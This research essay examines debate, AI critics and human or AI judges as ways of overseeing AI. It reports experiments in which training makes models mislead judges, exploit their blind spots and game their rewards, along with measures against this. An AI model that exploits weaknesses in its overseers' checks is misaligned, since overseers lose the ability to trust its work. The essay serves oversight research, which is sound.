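One false step is enough to ruin the argument, and a judge who checked all 1,024 steps would find it, but that takes a lot of effort. A judge who checks 100 steps at random has a 10 per cent chance of finding the false one. Otherwise the judge sees 100 sound steps, just as in an honest argument of the same length. For a 95 per cent chance, the judge would have to check 973 steps, which would take 81 hours at five minutes each.

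An honest debater can say that an argument must contain a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. Decomposition without an opponent has this problem too, because the AI can split a question into parts that it doesn't know how to answer. Prover-estimator debate avoids the problem only for arguments that withstand small errors.

### When decomposition loses

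In the report with 60 pieces, the judge's work depends heavily on the kind of argument. Suppose each piece takes 15 minutes to judge, including reading-in, and the judge always recognises a false piece. The judge wants at least a 95 per cent chance of catching a false conclusion. Combining the pieces normally takes 30 minutes, but if the findings may depend on each other, the judge also has to compare all 1,770 pairs, which takes 443 minutes at 15 seconds a pair. Judging the report directly takes 600 minutes.

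| Situation | Pieces judged | Minutes to combine | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| An opponent names the false piece | 1 | 30 | 45 |
| The conclusion is false only if at least 12 pieces are | 12 | 30 | 210 |
| The same, but findings may depend on each other | 12 | 473 | 653 |
| One piece is false and nobody can locate it | 57 | 30 | 885 |

Decomposition saves most of the judge's time when an opponent can find the error, or when the conclusion is robust enough for a random sample to suffice. It is worse than direct reading when the judge has to work out how the findings relate, and worse still when a single false piece is hidden among true ones. Smaller pieces make a hidden flaw harder to find. With 120 pieces, each taking five minutes plus five minutes of background reading, the judge's total time rises from 885 to 1,170 minutes.

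A designer could time people on each piece to learn whether the pieces are too small, but the times wouldn't reveal a hidden flaw in an AI's argument.

### What critiques save

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues measured how many more flaws people find with critiques and how much time this takes. They asked people to find as many flaws as they could, with no time limit, in summaries of passages of up to about 3,000 words. Some people worked alone, and others saw up to eight critiques written by a model.

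People with critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws. When the writer of a summary had deliberately hidden a flaw, people found it 45 per cent of the time with critiques and 27 per cent without. The writers of these summaries judged 71 per cent of the objections valid when people had critiques and 73 per cent when they did not. Valid objections rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary with critiques, which implies that invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39.

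An earlier test recorded how long people took.

| Critiques shown | Minutes per summary | Flaws reported | Minutes per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 | 0.74 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 5.82 | 1.06 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 6.26 | 1.31 | 4.8 |

People spent about the same time on each summary but found more in it. This helps if the aim is a thorough review, but a developer who wanted to pay for fewer hours would have saved almost nothing. Critiques did make people faster when they only had to choose the better of two answers. Any gain in accuracy from the model's critiques was too small to distinguish from chance.

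Most of the additional flaws were minor. People with critiques also rated the model's summaries lower, at 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. Some of this drop is probably deserved, since they found more of the hidden flaws. But there were no correct ratings to compare against, so we can't tell whether the lower ratings were more accurate.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested model-written critiques of computer code rather than of summaries. The critic models caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code, and for naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critique to a human one 63 per cent of the time. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. But the critics sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with a critic reported fewer of these than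 the critic did alone, and caught about as many real bugs.

In these teams, the person added little to the search and mainly helped by rejecting false reports. If each false report takes an hour to rule out, a critic that makes many of them could take more time than it saves.

### A critic helps a judge who checks

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked more closely at when a critic helps, using AI judges on programming tasks and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, the same model acting as critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. For comparison, the judge heard only the proposer defending its solution.

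The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairs of models. Judges in those pairs gained 7 to 16 points on a score that measures how well they recognise both right and wrong solutions. A commenter objected that this score favours judges who give balanced verdicts, so the researchers also reported plain accuracy, which rose by 8 to 11 percentage points in the same pairs. Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions.

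In all three of these pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge worked through the problem itself instead of just summarising the critique. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once a critic was present. The share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the solution itself fell from 82 to 31 per cent for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and from 67 to 53 per cent for Qwen3-4B, the smallest judge. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only when it is better than the unaided judge and the judge still works through the problem. But both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show how much each one matters.

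Even a judge that checks may rely heavily on the critic. On one measure, a judge that had benefited from debate scored 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. The critic's mistakes probably fall mostly on harder problems, which would explain part of the drop. The researchers still suspect that the judge often rubber-stamps what the critic says. A developer could get the same benefit by asking the better model directly, as long as that model is trying to be right.

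Nearly all of the improvement came from the critic's first message. In the pairs where debate helped, judges who saw only that message gave the same verdict as judges of the full debate 94 to 99 per cent of the time. If people behave the same way, they could skip the later speeches and read much less. But these critics could agree with the proposer, and they mostly erred by failing to object, so there were few false objections to answer. Later speeches may matter more when the critic must always object, as in the holiday debate.

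### When a few checks make the verdict worse

The judge's own checks can also do harm. In a small experiment in 2026, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about invented continents, with one copy arguing for the wrong answer. The judge was either the same model or the smaller Llama 3 8B. Only the debaters could read a page about the continent, but the judge could ask another model whether the page supported a particular statement. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won, with each figure based on 318 debates.

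| Checks allowed | Larger judge deceived (%) | Smaller judge deceived (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 18.6 |
| 1 | 8.8 | 21.4 |
| 2 | 9.4 | 26.1 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 23.0 |

With 20 checks, the larger judge made no mistakes in 39 debates. With no checks, it was already right in 312 of 318 debates, so checks could have corrected at most six errors. If they had corrected all six but overturned seven right verdicts, they would have done more harm than good. The earlier rule for when to check an answer leaves out this risk because it is based on the assumption that checks never raise false alarms.

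When the smaller judge went from right to wrong, it had usually chosen a poor question. In about 80 per cent of these cases, it asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater. It then wrongly treated the confirmation as support for that debater's whole case.

The larger judge more often received a misleading reply. In about 60 per cent of its new errors, it asked about a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater, and the model checking the page rejected the statement. In one case, the debater said that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The page recorded the payment but did not mention any dispute, and the model replied "no" instead of "not addressed". The judge then gave too much weight to that one detail.

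A judge can choose the wrong statement to examine or draw the wrong conclusion from a correct reply, and these errors need different remedies. An opponent or critic can point to the statement that matters, and a model of effort might predict which statements a judge will overlook, but neither would help with the second error. To separate the two, a researcher could choose the decisive statement for the judge and make sure that the reply is accurate, so that any remaining errors would come from inference.

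AI judges don't get tired or bored, so the experiment shows that a few checks can do harm even when the judge isn't trying to save effort. It doesn't show how often people would make the same mistakes. A person might see at once that a wrong detail about a penalty doesn't settle a question about a whole economy. But people do make similar errors, like the participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiment who took a failed search for contrary evidence as support for the AI. A designer who gives human judges a few checks should also test how well they judge with none.

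## What happens when AI is trained to win the judge's approval

In most of the human-judge experiments described so far, the AI had never trained on its judges' verdicts. When a developer uses a protocol for training, the AI learns from the verdicts it receives. A model of the judge can then guide training from start to finish only if it still predicts verdicts on the work the AI has learned to produce.

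### Why a fitted model can go out of date

Suppose a pilot study finds that judges miss 6 per cent of an AI's errors. Ordinary errors make up 98 per cent of the total, and judges miss 5 per cent of them. The other 2 per cent are in places where judges rarely look, and judges miss 60 per cent of those. Training rewards an error only if the judge misses it, so suppose each round scales the frequency of each kind of error in proportion to how often judges miss it.

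| Rounds of training | Errors in the blind spot (% of all errors) | Errors that judges miss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 20 | 16 |
| 2 | 75 | 46 |
| 3 | 97 | 58 |

The judges are equally careful in the first and last rows, but in the last row they miss almost ten times as large a share of the errors. The table leaves out correct answers. If being correct wins approval more reliably than hiding a mistake, the total number of errors will fall, and the developer may still be better off overall.

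After three rounds, the designer's model is useless if it was fitted to the average miss rate. A model with a separate miss rate for each kind of error is still correct, and the designer only has to count the errors of each kind again. But a pilot with 100 errors would contain about two from the blind spot, which is too few to measure a miss rate and perhaps too few for anyone to notice that they have something in common.

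Designing the protocol around the shortcuts that judges are known to take doesn't stop them from taking others. If the designer knows that judges skim references and adds a tool that checks them, false references stop winning approval. But errors that slip through a shortcut nobody has thought of will still win approval, and further training will favour them.

Supporters of modelling effort can reply that designers could use a resource-rational model to predict where training will push the errors, which is towards whatever takes too long to check. But that prediction depends on *d*, the chance that a check finds an error, and training can lower *d* even when judges work just as hard.

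### Training on a stand-in for human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, observed such a fall in two small language models. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs. Training used automated rewards instead of human verdicts. For the reading questions, the reward came from a model fitted either to people's ratings of similar arguments or to the general preferences of chatbot users. For the programs, the reward imitated the quick checks people had made in a pilot study.

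For 250 questions per task, people then judged the models' answers from before and after training. The 35 readers had three minutes for each answer, and the ten students who judged programs had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and training reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after (%) | Wrong answers approved, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
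| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9, 58.5 | 41.0, 65.1 |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8, 48.2 | 46.7, 70.2 |
| Programs, imitation of quick checks | 31.3, 45.7 | 29.6, 47.9 |

Training the AI raised the judges' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often its answers were right. In the first row, the judges were less accurate after training than a coin toss. Between 71 and 90 per cent of judges made more mistakes after the AI's training, so a few gullible judges don't explain the result.

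The judges worked at least as hard after the AI was trained. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after. The students spent slightly longer on each program, 558 seconds instead of 540, and ran slightly more tests. Their chance of rejecting a wrong program still fell from 70 to 52 per cent. A designer who relied on the 70 per cent figure would expect two independent reviewers to let 9 per cent of wrong programs through. After the AI's training, two would let 23 per cent through, and four would be needed to bring that below 10 per cent.

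The reward for programs was a simple model of how judges spend their effort, and it was a good one by the usual standard. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between two people's verdicts. A model can therefore predict a judge almost as well as another person can and still be unsafe to train on. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the AI models for being right, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

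### Training for answers that people can check

Rewarding only correct answers can cause a different problem by producing solutions that people with limited time find hard to judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* when they trained models at OpenAI on school mathematics. A model of how long a check takes could therefore go out of date even if the AI never gains from misleading anyone.

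To keep solutions readable, the researchers trained a large model, the prover, together with a smaller one, the verifier. In half of its attempts, the prover earned a reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the other half, for incorrect solutions that convinced it. After each round, the researchers retrained the verifier on solutions from all earlier rounds, using the known answers.

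The verifier became harder to fool, and people became better at judging the solutions the prover wrote in its honest role. Those solutions were right less often than those of a model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". But people became worse at judging the deliberately wrong solutions. The verifier had learned from each round of wrong solutions and the people had not, so practice against a small AI model had also made the prover better at fooling people.

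A developer would use only the honest role, and the results for that role are encouraging. But the method requires questions with known answers, and a developer who already knows the answer to every question has little need for a judge.

### Training debaters

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) adjusted GPT-4 Turbo to reproduce human judges' verdicts from two earlier experiments. They then trained a much smaller model to win this simulated judge's approval, either as a debater or as a consultant, on questions about stories the judge could not read.

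With training, the debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31 to 67 per cent. The judge's accuracy on 433 questions rose by four percentage points, although the debaters were not rewarded for making the judge accurate. The consultant also learned to convince the judge more often, but the judge became no more accurate.

To see whether the AI had only learned one judge's quirks, Arnesen and colleagues showed the arguments to a second judge, an unadjusted GPT-4o. The debaters' win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. Training had also led debaters to quote almost twice as much of the story, which would help any judge. But both judges were OpenAI models, so the close match is weaker evidence of how people would respond.

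Most of the benefit of debate came from hearing both sides, and rebuttals added little. The judge was right 68 per cent of the time with one consultant, 75 per cent after reading two consultants' cases side by side, and 77 per cent after debates. Neither of the two consultants had seen the other's case, so neither could rebut it.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes a larger experiment from August 2026. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task well. A Gemini 2.5 Flash model solved competition mathematics problems, and the same weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged throughout whether each answer was right. In the debate version, the solver model also played a critic, which earned the share of the judge's votes that the solver lost. The researchers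 had an answer key, but they used it in training only for the last row of the table.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems (%) | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6 | Accuracy fell |
| Judge who also read a critique | 74.7 | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Answer key | 77.3 | Accuracy levelled off |

The critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the judge's reward and the answer key's. The steadiness matters more in practice than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

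Without the critic, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training and became more superficial. With the critic, the judge kept working through the solutions step by step. The judge itself was not modified and was responding to changes in the solutions. A model of its effort fitted at the start of training would have overestimated its later effort by a factor of six. The number of words an AI writes is a poor measure of human effort, but people may also check less once an AI's work looks different.

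The critic also exploited the judge. In early tests with no limit on critique length, it won almost every debate. The researchers solved this by limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words, though this could cut off explanations of subtle errors. They also weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length. The weakened judge was fooled sooner, but letting the solver reply to the critique made up for much of the difference, while a reply did not help the ordinary judge.

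Making work easier to check did not protect the judge during training. To save the judge effort, the researchers had the solver work without a critic and write its solution in short numbered steps that the judge could check one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than in ordinary training and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that the format left the solver less capacity for the mathematics.

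In a smaller experiment in 2026, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote solutions to mathematics problems and criticised them, and Llama 3.1 8B judged. The solutions became more accurate during training, and improved more with a critic than without one. But in the longer debates, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 training steps, even as the solutions kept improving, because the critic learned to get correct solutions rejected. The researchers ran each version only once, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* notes that the model could already solve most of these problems before training.

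Inaccurate verdicts may be tolerable if a developer will keep only the solutions and discard the critic, as long as good solutions still do better than bad ones. They are much more serious if the developer also wants to use the protocol to check a deployed system.

Careful theory has not prevented such problems either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models in a version of prover-estimator debate. They matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but they still describe the outcome as "incentive misalignment".

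### How soon the judge is fooled

Judge hacking may depend on how much more capable the AI is than its judge, or it may depend mainly on the judge. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested both explanations using 12 pairings of small models on school mathematics. The judge marked each answer right or wrong without seeing the correct one. The table shows results for the smaller of the two models that Wang trained, which got 33 per cent of its answers right at the start of training. The second column gives the number of training steps it took for the judge's rate of rejecting wrong answers to fall by 30 per cent.

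| Judge | Steps until fooled | Answers accepted, before and after (%) | Answers right after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 13 | 62, 100 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 14 | 68, 100 | 9 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 17 | 59, 94 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 17 | 57, 91 | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 | 60, 88 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49 | 47, 58 | 33 |

Average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four percentage points in any of the 12 pairings. When the same training method rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the larger model improved by 5.4 points, so the judge was the cause of that model's weaker results. Rewarding correct answers did not clearly improve the smaller model.

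Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training ended up less deeply fooled, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The results for how quickly judges were fooled were less clear. In two comparisons that Wang planned in advance, the judge with the larger advantage over its model was fooled sooner. This contradicts the first explanation, but 12 pairings are too few to settle the question. Nearly all the judges were at least as large as the model they judged, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges weaker than the AI.

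Each training step used 64 answers, so the weakest judge was fooled after about 830 answers and the strongest after about 3,200. At three minutes per answer, a person would need about 41 hours to judge 830. People may well be harder to fool than a one-billion-parameter model that answers yes or no without reasoning, but these figures still suggest that a judge's accuracy can change over the number of verdicts collected in a single pilot study.

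Wang also tested whether measurements taken before training could predict how badly a judge would be fooled. Wang chose the one of eight candidates that had worked best on earlier judges, then tried it on three new ones. It ranked two of the three pairs of judges correctly, while the judge's initial ability to tell right from wrong ranked all three pairs correctly. The test was inconclusive because, with only three judges, a random ranking would be perfect one time in six. A designer who fits a model of a person's effort before training must make the same kind of prediction, and a person is harder to measure than the judges Wang tested.

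### Refitting the model during training

Designers could remeasure their judges periodically and adjust the protocol each time. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* hypothesises that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training prevents it. An unchanging model of the judge is a fixed source of reward if the AI trains on its predictions.

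Refitting has helped AI judges in experiments. It made the verifier in the experiment by Kirchner and colleagues harder to fool. It also helped in a 2026 experiment with small images, where the judge was a simple program that had to recognise a picture, such as a handwritten digit, from 4 of its 36 squares. A consultant who could see the whole picture named what it showed and chose all four squares. In debate, an opponent chose two of the four.

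When the judge had learned only from randomly chosen squares and then stayed fixed, a consultant that optimised as hard as possible named the right answer less often than one that chose squares at random, by 3 to 23 percentage points across six sets of images. Debate stayed within about four points of the random choice. When the researchers instead kept retraining the judge on the squares that the agents chose, debate no longer had a clear advantage, so its main benefit in this experiment had been to protect a judge that could not learn. For handwritten digits, consultancy and the shorter debates both gave the right answer about 94 per cent of the time with the retrained judge.

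The image judge learned from the right answer at every step, which people overseeing an AI would seldom have. Refitting also takes a lot of work. If each refit requires 1,000 verdicts at five minutes each, ten refits take more than 800 hours, and each refit needs new questions that resemble the AI's latest work and have known answers.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, adjust the rewards during training instead of a model of the judge. One AI, the solver, writes a program or declines to, and another, the auditor, decides whether to flag it. The researchers borrow from the economics of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the risk of punishment and the police weigh the benefit of an inspection against its cost. If *p* is the share of honest answers, the auditor's expected gain from an audit is

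(1 − *p*) × catch − *p* × false alarm − cost of audit

Suppose an auditor gains 10 for catching a misleading answer, loses 5 for a false alarm and loses 1 for every audit. If *p* is the share of honest answers, the auditor's expected gain from an audit is 9 − 15*p*, which is positive only when fewer than 60 per cent of answers are honest. Suppose the solver gains 2 from a misleading answer and loses 10 if an audit exposes it. It then benefits from misleading only when the auditor checks fewer than 20 per cent of answers. At 60 per cent honest answers and 20 per cent audits, neither side gains by changing its behaviour.

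Doubling the solver's penalty lowers the audit rate to 10 per cent and leaves honesty at 60 per cent, because the auditor responds to the larger penalty by checking less. Raising the auditor's reward for catching dishonesty from 10 to 40 increases honesty to 87 per cent. A judge who defers to a reliable AI responds to the same incentive as this auditor, so a designer who only increases the AI's penalty for dishonesty may lead the judge to check less.

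Real training does not settle at the balance point, so Agarwal and colleagues use a program that tries different sets of rewards and favours those that have recently worked best. On programming problems, this reduced confident wrong answers by up to 52 per cent compared with their best alternatives. The result supports adapting the rewards during training, but both players were AI models, and neither represented a person with limited time.

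### Limiting how hard the AI optimises

A developer can also limit how strongly the AI optimises for the judge's approval. In the image experiment, the researchers did this with a quantiliser, which ranks the options and picks at random from the highest-ranked share of them. This caps how often the AI can give a seriously misleading answer, whereas always taking the top option does not. If 0.1 per cent of an untrained AI's answers are seriously misleading, a random pick from the highest-ranked tenth will be misleading at most 1 per cent of the time, even if the judge ranks every misleading answer at the top.

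The consultant's answers became more accurate as the researchers limited it more strictly. On all six sets of images, it did best, or within 0.2 points of its best, when it chose squares at random, partly because random squares of a picture are informative. Random lines from a long report would seldom help a judge, so a limit this strict would remove most of the AI's usefulness.

The research group Arcadia Alignment found that the right limit depends on the task. As a substitute for training, the group had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write many answers to each question and selected the one that a weaker judge liked best. On programming problems, choosing from more answers increased the judge's approval but reduced accuracy. On visual puzzles, it raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. A limit suited to the programming problems would have lost much of the gain on the puzzles, and a developer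 without an answer key could not tell which case applied.

### Designing for several plausible judges

A designer who doubts the fitted model can choose settings that work tolerably for many possible judges. Suppose one debate format leads to 10 per cent wrong verdicts if the model is right and 40 per cent if judges use a shortcut that the model leaves out. A second format leads to 16 per cent and 20 per cent in the same two cases. The second format is better on average if the chance that judges use the shortcut is above 23 per cent. It may be worth choosing even when the chance is lower, because training will push the AI towards cases where the shortcut matters.

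None of these experiments trained an AI against a range of models of human judges, but two suggest what such training might achieve. The consultants trained by Arnesen and colleagues convinced the judge they were trained against more reliably than a second judge, so training them against both would probably have removed some of their reward for exploiting quirks. Wang showed a Llama judge wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges. Answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge hardly fooled the Llama judge, but those that had fooled the two stronger Qwen judges partly did, so the two families of judges shared some weaknesses.

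Juries apply this idea to real people. Another proposal lets a debater overrule a small fraction *ε* of human answers, which extends the idea to every judge whose errors stay within that fraction. Carro and colleagues tested juries without training the debaters, and they still describe preventing exploitation of the judge as an open challenge.

The judge's weaknesses that apply to many questions may be the easiest for an AI to learn. In the Gemini experiment, an AI trained on the answer key did much better on its training problems than on new ones, while an AI trained on the judge's verdicts won almost as much approval on new problems as on old ones. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* suggests that a judge's weaknesses vary less from question to question than mathematical skills do. If so, an AI could learn from a few badly judged questions a habit that wins approval on many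 others. But a weakness that appears across subjects should be easier to find in a pilot than one that appears only in certain subjects.

### Paying the opponent to expose shortcuts

An opposing debater could be rewarded for pointing out that an argument relies on something the judge is unlikely to check. The Gemini experiment tested a broader reward, which the critic received whenever the judge rejected a solution, for good reasons or bad. This protected the solver's accuracy when critiques were short, but it also gave the critic an incentive to attack correct solutions. The researchers had instructed the critic to admit when a solution was right, but late in training it rarely did.

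The researchers also tried rewarding the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, using the answer key and a fixed solver. The critic improved only slowly. The same model readily learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when it gave the verdict itself, so the difficulty was in persuading the judge.

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment found that adding an ordinary critic reduced exploitation of the judge on programming problems and formal proofs, and that selecting the most effective critiques gave no significant further gain. In preliminary runs of the Gemini experiment, an untrained critic was no better than no critic. The amount of optimisation may explain the difference. An untrained critic may be enough against the best of 20 answers but fall behind a solver that keeps learning. Arcadia Alignment suggests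 that its test may not have applied enough optimisation for a better critic to help.

These experiments did not test a reward specifically for exposing shortcuts. A designer could provide one by letting the opponent flag a passage, sending some flagged cases to a second judge with much more time, and rewarding the opponent if the slower verdict differs from the quick one. With a reward of 4 for a successful flag and a penalty of 1 for a false one, flagging raises the opponent's expected reward whenever the chance of a changed verdict is above 20 per cent. A model of effort could help the designer choose these amounts and decide how much extra time the second judge needs. The slower verdicts would also provide a steady record of where quick verdicts fail, which the designer needs to refit the model. But if both judges share a mistake, the opponent gets no reward for exposing it.
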